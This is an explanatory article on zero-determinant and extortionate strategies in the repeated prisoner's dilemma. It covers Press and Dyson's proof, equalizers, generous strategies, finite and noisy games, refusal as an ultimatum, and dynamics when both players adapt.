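# Zero-determinant extortion and the exploitation of adaptive players in repeated games

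## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and players who learn

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player has a selfish reason to betray the other, but both end up worse off if both do than if neither does. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The mathematician Albert Tucker then gave it its familiar story, in which a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each freedom for testifying against the other. In the repeated version, the same two players meet many times, and each can respond to what the other did earlier. Economists, biologists and political scientists use the repeated game as a standard model of how cooperation arises among self-interested parties.

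Players in a repeated game also tend to learn, doing more of what has earned them points and less of what hasn't. This is often harmless, but a player who can predict how the other will learn may be able to steer that learning and win most of the points.

### A single round

Each player either cooperates or defects, without knowing what the other has chosen. These are the usual payoffs, with the row player's points first:

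| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting gives Row a higher payoff either way, so game theorists call it dominant. Column can reason the same way, so both defect and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had cooperated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), each player needs to know only their own payoffs to reason this way, and doesn't need to know whether the other is rational.

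A player's best response to an opponent's strategy is the strategy that earns the player the most against it. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, if each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round. Both players would gain by switching to cooperation together, but the definition considers only changes by one player, and a player who switches alone drops from 1 point to 0.

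### Why repetition changes the answer

In theory, repetition helps players cooperate only if they don't know which round is the last. Suppose they know that the game lasts exactly ten rounds. Both defect in the tenth because there are no later rounds to influence. Since both expect this, they know that nothing they do in the ninth round will change the tenth, so they defect in the ninth as well. The same reasoning, known as backward induction, applies to every earlier round, so they defect from the start.

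People don't play like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they behave in long games of known length much as they do in games of unknown length, except in the last few rounds. After Flood and Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play a hundred rounds, Nash explained the result by pointing out that people cannot reason backwards through that many moves. This was an early appeal to what researchers now call bounded rationality, meaning decision-making with limited information, time and computing power, often by rules of thumb.

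Take away the known ending and cooperation can pay even for a perfect calculator. Let δ be the probability that another round follows the present one, and suppose the other player uses tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and after that copies whatever its opponent did last. Only three ways of playing against it are worth considering:

- Cooperating throughout earns 3 every round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ).
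- Defecting throughout earns 5 once and then 1 every round, for 5 + δ/(1 − δ).
- Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for 5/(1 − δ²).

Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns more than steady defection when δ, the chance of another round, is above 1/2, and more than alternating between the two when δ is above 2/3. So when δ is above 2/3, no strategy earns more against tit-for-tat than cooperating every time. Game theorists call δ the "shadow of the future".

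Cooperation still isn't inevitable, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by cooperating alone. According to the folk theorem, every frequency of mutual cooperation, from never to always, occurs in some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. We therefore can't predict how a repeated game will go from the equilibrium concept, and a good deal depends on how the players arrive at their strategies.

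### Strategies that remember one round

A memory-one strategy is a rule that gives the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. With C for cooperation and D for defection, and the player's own move written first, the outcomes in order are CC, CD, DC and DD. Four numbers then describe the strategy, apart from its opening move. The classic examples use only ones and zeros:

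| Strategy | Vector | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | (1, 1, 1, 1) | Cooperates whatever happened |
| Always defect | (0, 0, 0, 0) | Defects whatever happened |
| Tit-for-tat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | Copies the other player's last move |
| Win-stay lose-shift | (1, 0, 0, 1) | Repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3, changes it after earning 1 or 0 |

Tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift look alike but behave differently after a mistake. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. In the next round the other copies the defection while the first returns to cooperating, and they take turns defecting from then on, averaging 2.5 points each instead of 3. Two win-stay lose-shift players recover from the same accident after one round of mutual defection. But win-stay lose-shift does poorly against a player who always defects, because it returns to cooperation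 every second round and averages half a point while the defector averages 3.

Limiting a player to one round of memory matters less than one would think. In *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), the computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson proved that if one player looks back only one round, then however the other uses a longer history, both players' scores are exactly what they would be if the other had used some memory-one strategy. A longer memory can still help a player work out what sort of opponent they face.

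### Adapting and looking ahead

An adaptive player changes behaviour to raise their own score, without reasoning about how the opponent will respond. A forward-looking player considers how their present moves will change the opponent's later behaviour. This difference can matter a great deal even in a ten-round game.

Ben is an adaptive player. He defects in round 1, cooperates in round 2, and from then on picks whichever move has earned him more per round so far. His opponent, Ann, knows his rule.

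If Ann takes the dominant move and defects every time, she earns 1 point in the first round and 5 in the second. Ben has now had 1 point from defecting and 0 from cooperating, so he defects for the rest of the game, and each player earns 1 point a round. Ann finishes with 14 points and Ben with 9.

Now suppose Ann looks ahead. She defects in round 1 so that Ben gets little from defecting. In round 2 she cooperates, giving up 2 points to make cooperation look good to Ben. After that she can defect against him quite often, provided she cooperates just enough to keep his average payoff from cooperating above the 1 point he remembers from defecting.

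| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's move | D | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Ann's move | D | C | D | C | D | D | C | D | D | D |
| Ben's points | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann's points | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ben's average from cooperating | – | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.29 | 1.13 | 1 |

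Ann finishes with 40 points and Ben with 10, the same score he would have got from ten rounds of mutual defection. He cooperated nine times in a row, and each time it was the right choice according to his own calculations.

Ben's rule works well when both players follow it. They defect together once and then cooperate to the end, for 28 points each. Ben's mistake is to ignore that Ann chooses her moves for their effect on him. The example makes this easy for Ann, though, because she knows Ben's rule exactly, and he never becomes suspicious, compares his total with hers or changes the rule. Much of what researchers have been trying to find out is how far an advantage like hers survives without those conditions.

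Press and Dyson make nearly the same distinction. Their "evolutionary" player improves his own score by some optimization scheme without considering the opponent's strategy, while their player with a "theory of mind" assumes that the opponent has a strategy and can change it. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak, two pioneers of evolutionary game theory, objected to the word "evolutionary" in Press and Dyson's *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), an exchange on the website Edge. They pointed out that evolution requires a population, whereas a single player of this kind merely adapts.

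### What most people believed before 2012

Most of what people outside game theory knew about the repeated game came from two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Axelrod invited people to submit programs and matched each program against every other program, a copy of itself, and a player that moved at random. The first tournament drew 14 entries, and Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, won. Axelrod sent the results to everyone entering the second tournament. It had 63 programs, some much more sophisticated, and tit-for-tat won again.

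Axelrod thought tit-for-tat succeeded because it is never the first to defect, retaliates at once, forgives as soon as the other side returns to cooperation, and is easy to understand. It never outscores its partner in a match, because it defects only in reply to a defection. It won on average score because it settled into cooperation with many partners, while more exploitative programs got stuck in mutual retaliation.

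Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, tested how robust tit-for-tat's win was by getting the surviving Fortran code of the 63 entries running again and replaying the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the replays. A program by Otto Borufsen, which adds ways to escape feuds to tit-for-tat, won 31%, so it could have won the original tournament with different random numbers. The field was also favorable to tit-for-tat, since the programs cooperated on about 75% of moves and many had been written with tit-for-tat in mind. When the team gave every move a 1% chance of coming out wrong, tit-for-tat fell behind Borufsen's program, which itself came only tenth. When they added 209 newer strategies, no original entry finished higher than sixteenth. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated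 Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every kind of tournament.

The tournaments support only the modest claim that reciprocity does well among other reciprocators. The popular lesson was broader. William Poundstone, who wrote a book about the game, recalled it in the Edge exchange as "Don't be too clever, don't be unfair." Press and Dyson describe a more technical version among specialists, who generally assumed that no simple strategy would let one player enforce a claim to an unfair share.

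In 2012, Press and Dyson found the "zero-determinant" strategies and proved that some of them hold the two players' scores in a fixed and unequal relation. It had been natural to assume that no strategy could do this, because the two positions in the game are interchangeable and tit-for-tat, the best-known rule that tied the players' scores together, tied them equally. Axelrod's tournaments were also unlikely to reveal the error. The entries were finished programs, and the longest match in the second tournament ran to 308 moves, which leaves little time for an opponent to slowly revise its whole way of playing based on what scores well.

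### Foresight on one side only

To profit from foreseeing how Ben would learn, Ann needed a good model of his learning and the ability to calculate a plan around it. Ordinary people seldom have either when they deal with each other. They guess at each other's habits, forget things, and don't compute ten moves ahead. If both sides are limited in the same way, neither has much of an advantage.

An AI adviser could change that for whichever side has one. Software could in principle estimate from past dealings how a particular person reacts to good and bad treatment, then work out which sequence of moves would lead that person to behave in the way most profitable for its user. The other person would play as well as before, but would now face an opponent who can plan ahead. It is far from clear that this would work, because people may not adapt as readily as Ben does, and someone who notices they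 are losing 40 to 10 may well prefer to make both players worse off.

Several kinds of evidence bear on this. Theorems establish what a strategy guarantees against every possible opponent, but only if the real situation matches the mathematical game, which it never quite does. Simulations show which strategies prosper in a given population, though the answer can change with the population, as it did for tit-for-tat. Only experiments with people can settle whether a person will accept an unequal deal or give up points to punish it, and these take place in laboratories, for modest stakes. Other researchers train software agents to influence how other agents learn, to find out whether a machine can develop Ann's kind of foresight without having it explained. Studies in which AI agents act on people's behalf come closest to the case of an adviser on one side.

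## How a zero-determinant strategy ties two scores together

Zero-determinant strategies are memory-one strategies that a player can fix before the game to make the two long-run average scores satisfy an equation she has chosen, whatever the opponent does. This is surprising because both scores depend as much on the opponent's moves as on hers. The proof is short, and most of what researchers know about these strategies follows from it fairly directly.

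As in Press and Dyson's paper, X ("she") is the player who commits to the strategy and Y ("he") is her opponent. Outcomes list X's move first, so DC means X defected and Y cooperated. X cooperates with probability p₁ after CC, p₂ after CD, p₃ after DC and p₄ after DD. Their average scores per round over an endless game are s_X and s_Y.

### The condition and the proof

X picks three numbers, α, β and γ, and looks for probabilities that satisfy four equations, one for each outcome of the previous round:

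| Last outcome | X's payoff | Y's payoff | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 3 | 3 | p₁ − 1 = 3α + 3β + γ |
| CD | 0 | 5 | p₂ − 1 = 5β + γ |
| DC | 5 | 0 | p₃ = 5α + γ |
| DD | 1 | 1 | p₄ = α + β + γ |

In other words, the vector (p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃, p₄) has to equal α times X's payoffs plus β times Y's payoffs plus γ. If it does, and if all four probabilities lie between 0 and 1, then whatever Y does,

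αs_X + βs_Y + γ = 0.

Press and Dyson proved this with matrices. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a more elementary proof, which goes like this.

The left-hand side of each equation is the change in X's probability of cooperating from one round to the next. After CC, she has just cooperated (probability 1) and will cooperate again with probability p₁, so the change is p₁ − 1. After DC, she has just defected (probability 0) and will cooperate with probability p₃, so the change is p₃. The right-hand side is α times X's payoff in the round, plus β times Y's payoff, plus γ.

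Now let c(n) be the probability that X cooperates in round n. Averaging the four equations over the possible outcomes of that round gives

c(n + 1) − c(n) = α × (X's expected payoff in round n) + β × (Y's expected payoff in round n) + γ.

When we add this up over rounds 1 to N, nearly everything on the left cancels, leaving c(N + 1) − c(1). This is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1 however long the game runs. If we then divide both sides by N and let N grow, the left side shrinks to zero and the right side becomes αs_X + βs_Y + γ.

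The argument holds whatever strategy Y plays. He influences how often each outcome occurs, but after every outcome X's chance of cooperating shifts by exactly the amount by which that round's scores missed her equation. Because that chance must stay between 0 and 1, the misses average out to zero over many rounds.

### Where the name comes from

Press and Dyson's own proof assumes at first that Y also has a memory-one strategy. The two strategies together then give the probability of moving from any outcome to any other, which makes a table of four rows and four columns. From this table one can work out how often each outcome occurs in the long run, and so both average scores. Press and Dyson found that αs_X + βs_Y + γ equals a fraction with a determinant on top. (A determinant is a single number computed from a square table of numbers, and it is zero whenever two columns of the table are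 the same.)

This determinant can be rearranged, without changing its value, so that one column contains only X's probabilities, in the form (p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃, p₄), and another contains only Y's. The last column contains α times X's payoffs plus β times Y's payoffs plus γ. X can therefore make her column equal to the last one, whatever Y does. Two equal columns make the determinant zero, so the combination of scores is also zero.

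### Setting the other player's score

If X sets α to zero, her own score drops out of the equation and she fixes Y's score. Game theorists call such a strategy an equalizer. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund described equalizers in 1997, though Press and Dyson didn't know of any earlier work on the wider class of zero-determinant strategies.

Take the strategy (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4). It satisfies the four equations with α = 0, β = −1/4 and γ = 1/2, so it forces −s_Y/4 + 1/2 = 0, or s_Y = 2. Two extreme opponents show how this works:

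- If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 2/3 of rounds. Y gets 3 points in those rounds and 0 in the others, for an average of 2. X averages 3.67.
- If Y always defects, X cooperates in 1/4 of rounds. Y gets 5 points in those rounds and 1 in the others, again for an average of 2. X averages only 0.75.

X can hold Y to any average between 1 and 3 in this way. Press and Dyson suggest that she could also change the target over time, raising Y's score when he does something she likes and lowering it when he doesn't. She would have to do this slowly, because she needs many rounds to see how he is behaving.

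X can't fix her own score, however. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, prove a general test that explains why. To hold a quantity at a target, a player needs one way of playing a round that puts it at or above the target whatever the opponent does, and another that puts it at or below. X has both for Y's score, since he gets at least 3 when she cooperates and at most 1 when she defects. But her own score depends too much on Y. She gets at least 3 a round if he always cooperates and at most 1 if he always defects, so she can't hold it at the same number in both cases. The algebra gives the same result. When β = 0, the only valid probabilities are (1, 1, 0, 0), which means X repeats her opening move forever. Then α and γ are also zero, and the equation reduces to 0 = 0.

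### Extortion

X can't guarantee herself a particular score, but she can guarantee herself a particular share. Suppose she wants her surplus over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 to be χ times Y's:

s_X − 1 = χ(s_Y − 1).

Move everything to one side and multiply by a positive number φ, which doesn't change the relation. This gives α = φ, β = −φχ and γ = φ(χ − 1). Putting these into the four equations produces the extortion formula:

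- p₁ = 1 − 2φ(χ − 1)
- p₂ = 1 − φ(4χ + 1)
- p₃ = φ(χ + 4)
- p₄ = 0

The extortion factor χ determines the line the two scores lie on. φ only determines how sharply X reacts to each round, and it can't exceed 1/(4χ + 1), because a larger value would make p₂ negative. Since X can always choose a small enough φ, there is an extortionate strategy for every χ above 1. With χ = 1 and φ = 1/5, the formula gives (1, 0, 1, 0), which is tit-for-tat.

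Press and Dyson's example uses χ = 3 and φ = 1/26, the midpoint of φ's permitted range. X then plays (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). After a round of mutual cooperation, she defects about one time in seven. She cooperates half the time when only Y defected, about a quarter of the time when only she defected, and never after mutual defection.

If Y always cooperates, X's long-run frequency of cooperation c has to satisfy c = (11/13)c + (7/26)(1 − c), so c = 7/11. Y gets 3 points in 7/11 of rounds and nothing in the rest, for an average of 21/11. X gets 3 in those rounds and 5 in the rest, for 41/11. The surpluses are 30/11 and 10/11, which is 3 to 1. If Y always defects, X sooner or later defects as well and never cooperates again, so both average 1 and there is no surplus to divide. Other opponents land on the same line:

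| Y's strategy | Y's score | X's score | Y's surplus | X's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.91 | 3.73 | 0.91 | 2.73 |
| Cooperate at random, half the time | 1.52 | 2.56 | 0.52 | 1.56 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1.45 | 2.36 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat does as badly here as constant defection. X eventually defects, tit-for-tat defects in return, and once both defect in the same round, neither cooperates again.

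### Why the opponent does best by giving in

The line slopes upward, so Y can raise his own score only by raising X's. His best score is at the highest point on the line that the game's payoffs allow. When χ is above 1, only CC and DC occur at that point, so Y gets his best score by cooperating every time.

Constant defection also puts the two scores on a line, but X's score falls as Y's rises. Against it, Y gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, while X gets 5 and 1. X does better when Y cooperates, but Y does better by defecting, and each point he gains lowers her score by four. An extortioner gives up some of what she could take from a cooperator so that Y raises her score when he raises his own.

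This also limits how greedy she can be. If Y cooperates fully, the scores are s_X = (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ) and s_Y = (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ):

| Extortion factor χ | X's best score | Y's best score | What Y gains over always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| No limit | 4.33 | 1 | 0 |

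Raising the factor from 3 to 10 earns X only 0.4 more points per round, and it removes about two thirds of Y's incentive to cooperate. As the factor grows without limit, Y's score approaches 1 whatever he does, so his incentive to cooperate disappears.

Full cooperation is Y's best reply, but he may not find it. If he improves his strategy in small steps, he could in principle get stuck somewhere worse. Press and Dyson first looked at a Y who starts by always defecting. Suppose he begins to cooperate occasionally after mutual defection. He loses a point each time, but X sometimes cooperates in the next round, and Y gains 4 points if he has gone back to defecting by then. With the usual payoffs, the gains outweigh the losses. If mutual defection scored nearly as much as mutual cooperation, they wouldn't, and this first step wouldn't improve his score. Press and Dyson then simulated a Y who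 makes small improvements against an extortioner with χ = 5. They tried many assumptions about which parts of his strategy he changes most easily, and he always ended at full cooperation.

They had no proof that this always happens. Chen and Zinger later proved it for endless games, and Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose (2021), in *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games*, extended the proof to games in which later rounds count for less. Their result requires the players' combined payoff when only one defects to lie between their combined payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, which it does here (5 lies between 2 and 6). Y can then start from any memory-one strategy and make improvements in any order, and if he continues until none is left, he ends up cooperating in every round.

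These strong results assume a rather idealized learner, since Y knows exactly what each change to his strategy would earn him in the long run. A person has to guess this from a limited number of rounds while X randomizes, and a gain of 0.31 points is presumably harder to notice than one of 1.25.

### Generous strategies

X doesn't have to measure from the mutual-defection payoff. She can choose any baseline κ between 1 and 3 and enforce

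s_X − κ = χ(s_Y − κ).

The strategy is extortionate when κ = 1. When κ = 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013), by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, calls it generous. Neither player's long-run score can exceed 3 on this line, because the two scores would then add up to more than 6, the maximum possible. Any shortfall from 3 is larger for X than for the other player.

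For χ = 3, one such strategy is (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11). If Y always cooperates, both players end up cooperating and average 3. If Y always defects, X cooperates in 4/13 of rounds, so Y averages 2.23 and X averages 0.69. X's average is then 2.31 below 3, three times Y's shortfall of 0.77.

Y's best reply is again to cooperate, and his incentive to do so is 0.77 points a round, close to the 0.91 he has against the χ = 3 extortioner. But X gets 3 points a round from a cooperator, while the extortioner gets 3.73, and a stubborn defector lowers her score far more than his own. The better strategy for her therefore depends on whom she expects to meet and, in a population, on [what everyone else is playing].

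### Longer memories and other ways out

Y can't move the scores off the line by remembering the whole game, changing his strategy every round, or knowing X's four probabilities. The elementary proof uses only X's response to the last round, so the same cancellation takes place in each case.

Press and Dyson showed that some memory-one strategy would give Y the same scores as his longer-memory strategy. To see why, suppose that after mutual cooperation Y cooperates again only if some complicated feature of the game's history is present, which happens 60% of the time. X doesn't look at that history, so for her purposes Y might as well be cooperating with probability 0.6.

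Earlier proofs for endless games assumed that each player's average score settles to a long-run value, but Y can prevent this by alternating between ever longer stretches of cooperation and defection. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (Ueda, 2026) shows that X's equation still holds in the long run. If X plays tit-for-tat, for example, both averages may swing forever, but the expected gap between the players' total scores never exceeds 5 points, so the expected gap between their averages shrinks to zero.

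A longer memory doesn't let X enforce more relations between the scores either. Dimou and McAvoy proved that if any strategy can enforce a given relation, so can one based only on the previous round, provided X remembers her probability of cooperating in that round as well as what Y did.

### Games that end

If a game lasts a fixed number of rounds, the sum in the proof stops early, and Ueda derived an exact bound on the expected error from this. For the equalizer above, Y's expected total stays within 4 points of 2 per round, so his expected average is off by at most 0.4 after 10 rounds and 0.04 after 100. The χ = 3 extortioner controls the scores less precisely. The running difference between her surplus and three times Y's can reach 26 points, although if she opens with defection the error is never to her disadvantage. These bounds apply to expected scores, and luck can move the totals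 further in any one short game.

As in any game with a known last round, Y also gains by defecting at the end. Cooperating throughout is therefore no longer quite his best reply, even though X has lost little control over the scores.

If instead another round follows each one with probability δ, X can adjust her probabilities so that the relation between expected scores holds exactly. Ichinose and Masuda (2017), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, worked out when this is possible. With the usual payoffs, equalizers need a δ of at least 1/2, and extortionate and generous strategies need a higher δ. A generous player must cooperate in the first round, and an extortioner must defect. An extortioner who cooperated first against someone who always defects would fall behind and never catch up.

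For χ = 3, their formula requires δ to be at least 9/13, or an average game length of just over three rounds. In a game that averages ten rounds (δ = 0.9), X can defect first and then play (8/9, 7/18, 7/18, 0). If Y always cooperates, X scores 3.73 and Y scores 1.91, the same as in the endless game.

An extortioner who demands less needs longer games. With χ = 1.1, games must average 27 rounds. When X defects against a cooperator, she gets ahead of her target share and has to offset the lead by cooperating. With χ = 3, one such defection puts her 7 points ahead, and each round of mutual cooperation reduces the lead by 4. With χ = 1.1, it puts her 5.1 points ahead, and each round of mutual cooperation reduces the lead by only 0.2. In the extreme case of exactly equal shares, Dimou and McAvoy show that tit-for-tat guarantees equal scores only if the game never ends.

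### Mistakes and hidden payoffs

X's mistakes affect the line, but Y's don't, because the proof covers anything he might do. An extortioner must never cooperate after mutual defection, but she sometimes will if she misreads Y's last move. If the χ = 3 extortioner misreads 5% of Y's moves, an opponent who always defects averages 1.11 to her 0.97, so she is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as her opponent. An opponent who always cooperates gets 1.80 instead of 1.91, because she sometimes mistakes his cooperation for defection and punishes him. Y's gain from always cooperating rather than always defecting therefore falls from 0.91 to 0.69.

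No choice of probabilities restores exact extortion under these conditions, because X would have to stop cooperating after DC as well as DD, and the strategy would then no longer enforce a linear relation between the scores. But errors do little damage when they are rare. Equalizers, by contrast, can be adjusted for a known error rate, because their probabilities can all lie well inside the range from 0 to 1.

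A more serious difficulty is that the theorem is about the payoffs in the table, and people may care about other things. *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency* (Liu, Wang and Wu, 2026) studies players who feel discomfort whenever they act against their own values, for instance by defecting while believing they should cooperate. The opponent can't observe these values. Once this discomfort counts towards the scores, zero-determinant strategies no longer exist. X may still control how many points the other player gets, but she can't hold a combination of the two adjusted scores at an exact value. Under some conditions she can keep it above or below a chosen level.

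### The opponent chooses the point

Even when every assumption holds, X can only fix the line on which the two scores fall, and Y's play determines where on that line they end up. Her surplus is guaranteed to be three times his, so if his is zero, hers is too. The mathematics alone can't predict that she will actually get 3.73 points a round. That prediction also assumes that Y will keep raising his own score and won't mind what she gets.

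Y might refuse, out of resentment or in the hope that she will relent. If he always defects against the χ = 3 extortioner, he lowers his own score by 0.91 points a round and hers by 2.73.

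## When the other player refuses or adapts back

Y loses points by refusing an extortioner, so refusing makes sense only if it might change what she does. Press and Dyson argue that if Y believes it might, the two are playing an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Y accepts by cooperating and rejects by defecting, and a rejection leaves each of them with 1 point a round. An extortioner with χ = 3 in effect offers Y a quarter of the surplus above that point, 0.91 points a round to her 2.73.

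Unlike the responder in a single ultimatum game, Y can refuse for a while and hope for a better offer. If X eventually lowers her extortion factor to 1, both players score 3 per round. Compared with giving in, Y loses 0.91 points in each round he refuses and gains 1.09 in each round of the fair deal. He comes out ahead if the fair deal lasts more than five sixths as long as his refusal did.

A standoff is worse for X. While it lasts, she earns 2 points a round less than if she had offered a fair deal at once, and if Y later gives in, she earns only 0.73 points a round more than under the fair deal. Y would have to comply for 2.75 times as long as the standoff lasted before X gained overall from holding out. So if both can still change their minds, Y has the better reason to hold out.

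X can escape this by making herself unable to respond. Press and Dyson imagine that she fixes her strategy and goes to lunch, so Y's resistance is futile because she isn't there to be persuaded. They recommend this only against an opponent who merely adapts. If X thinks Y has a theory of mind, they advise her to stay, watch for signs of refusal and perhaps lower her extortion factor. That caution seems right, because going to lunch only works on such a player if he knows she has gone. If he thinks she is still watching, he may keep refusing, and both will earn 1 point a round until she returns.

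### Why extortion needs commitment

X also has to keep to her strategy when it succeeds. Miyagawa and colleagues, who proved that an adaptive Y ends up cooperating in every round, also showed that raising any of his four cooperation probabilities never lowers his score, so all four can rise until further increases gain him nothing. Cooperating in the opening round can lower his score while those probabilities are still rising, but raises it once they have stopped. Against an extortioner, he ends up cooperating at the start, after mutual cooperation, and after she has defected against him.

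At that point nothing deters X from defecting every time. She would earn 5 points a round instead of 3.73, and Y would go on cooperating until he changed his strategy. But he would earn nothing, and an adaptive player would soon learn to defect. Extortion and full cooperation are therefore not a Nash equilibrium between memory-one players, because only Y is playing a best response. X has to give up 1.27 points a round to keep him cooperating. If Y had a longer memory, he could help hold her to this by counting her defections and threatening to stop cooperating if she took more than her share.

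If both players commit to extortion, neither earns a surplus. If both use χ = 3, for example, X's surplus must be three times Y's, and Y's must be three times X's. X's surplus must then equal nine times itself, so both surpluses are zero and both players score 1. Sigmund and Nowak made this point in their reply to Press and Dyson.

In Press and Dyson's exchange on Edge, Press proposed a treaty for two players who both know the theory. Each uses an equalizer to set the other's score to 3. If one player's score drops, that player may lower the other's by the same amount for the same length of time. One such equalizer, (1, 2/3, 1/2, 1/3), gives an opponent an average of 3 whatever the opponent does, but the player using it averages only 0.5 against someone who always defects.

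Neither player can affect their own score, so neither gains directly from honouring the treaty or cheating on it. Only the threat of retaliation gives them a reason to cooperate, so both have to keep watching each other.

### Whether extortion "dominates"

Press and Dyson wrote in their title that the new strategies "dominate any evolutionary opponent", and some commentators concluded that selfishness had beaten tit-for-tat after all. Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, called the discovery astounding but thought this conclusion was wrong. Tit-for-tat won its tournaments without outscoring any opponent in a match, whereas an extortioner tends to outscore its opponent in matches where both score poorly.

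Extortion doesn't beat tit-for-tat either. The two end up in mutual defection, which is how a player with a theory of mind would reject an unfair ultimatum. If the extortioner then turns fair, tit-for-tat goes straight back to cooperating with her. An extortioner can exploit some opponents that tit-for-tat can't, but as Shulman points out, so can a player who always defects.

Shulman is right that extortion isn't a dominant strategy, since it earns 1 against tit-for-tat when steady cooperation would earn 3. Press and Dyson proved the narrower claim that, with the usual payoffs, an extortioner never does worse than her opponent in the long run, and earns more than 3 if he finds his best reply. Shulman accepts that extortion succeeds against a single adaptive opponent. His criticism is a good one against sweeping claims about the evolution of selfishness, but it doesn't reduce the danger to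 one person in one long relationship.

He also suggests that we can equally describe a player with a theory of mind as following one strategy with a long memory, even if the player seems to switch strategies by refusing for 200 rounds and then relenting. Such a strategy can't move the scores off X's line while she keeps to her own strategy. Once X starts responding to the other player's refusals, though, she has a longer memory too and is no longer playing a zero-determinant strategy, so Press and Dyson's theorem doesn't determine how the scores over the whole game will relate.

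### When both players adapt

Ueda remarks that zero-determinant strategies produce cooperation through the opponent's learning rather than anyone's rationality. In all the results so far, only the opponent learns. If X adapts too, the outcome depends a good deal on what each player is trying to improve.

Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, studied zero-determinant players who adjust both their baseline and their extortion factor. When two such players have the same baseline, both score exactly that baseline, whatever their factors are. Two extortioners, whose baseline is 1, therefore score 1 each. If one of two χ = 3 extortioners raises her baseline from 1 to 1.4, then by their formula her score rises to 1.1 and the other's to 1.3.

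If she cares about her own points, this is an improvement, and raising her baseline further will keep increasing her score until the baseline reaches 3 and she is fully generous. But if she compares herself with the other player, she will want to undo the change, because it has just put her behind. The same happens in the evolutionary model. In a population of two, where each player's sole competitor is also their partner, payoffs fall to the minimum. In a very large population, players who start with extortion factors above 1 become generous.

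But caring only about one's own points doesn't guarantee a fair result. In *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Fujimoto and Kaneko (2019) gave two players the same learning rule. Each player's strategy consists of two probabilities, one for cooperating after the other player cooperates and one for cooperating after the other defects. Both players gradually change these in the direction that would raise their own score if the other's strategy stayed fixed. With the usual payoffs, a pair can end in mutual cooperation, mutual defection or a lasting unequal relationship, depending on the players' starting strategies.

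Their equations allow, for example, this stable outcome:

| | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Cooperates overall | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better-off player | 53% | 10% | 40% | 3.12 |
| Worse-off player | 98% | 51% | 70% | 1.62 |

Neither player can gain by slightly changing either probability. The worse-off player still gets more than the 1 point of mutual defection, and the better-off player gets more than the 3 points of mutual cooperation. The inequality lasts because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. The player whose partner mostly cooperates therefore has more reason to defect, while the partner gives up less by cooperating. When Fujimoto and Kaneko raised the payoff for mutual cooperation to 4.5, defecting no longer gained more against a cooperator than against a defector, and every pair ended in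 mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

Small differences at the start can decide who exploits whom. In one set of runs, the payoff for mutual cooperation was 3.25, and one player started close to tit-for-tat, cooperating 90% of the time after cooperation and 10% after defection. The second player started with the same 90% rate after cooperation, but its rate after defection varied between runs. When that rate was 10%, the pair ended in full cooperation. At 25%, the second player ended up exploited. At 65%, it was exploited at first, but it started punishing the first player and the pair recovered full cooperation. At 70%, the punishment went too far, and the second player ended up exploiting the first.

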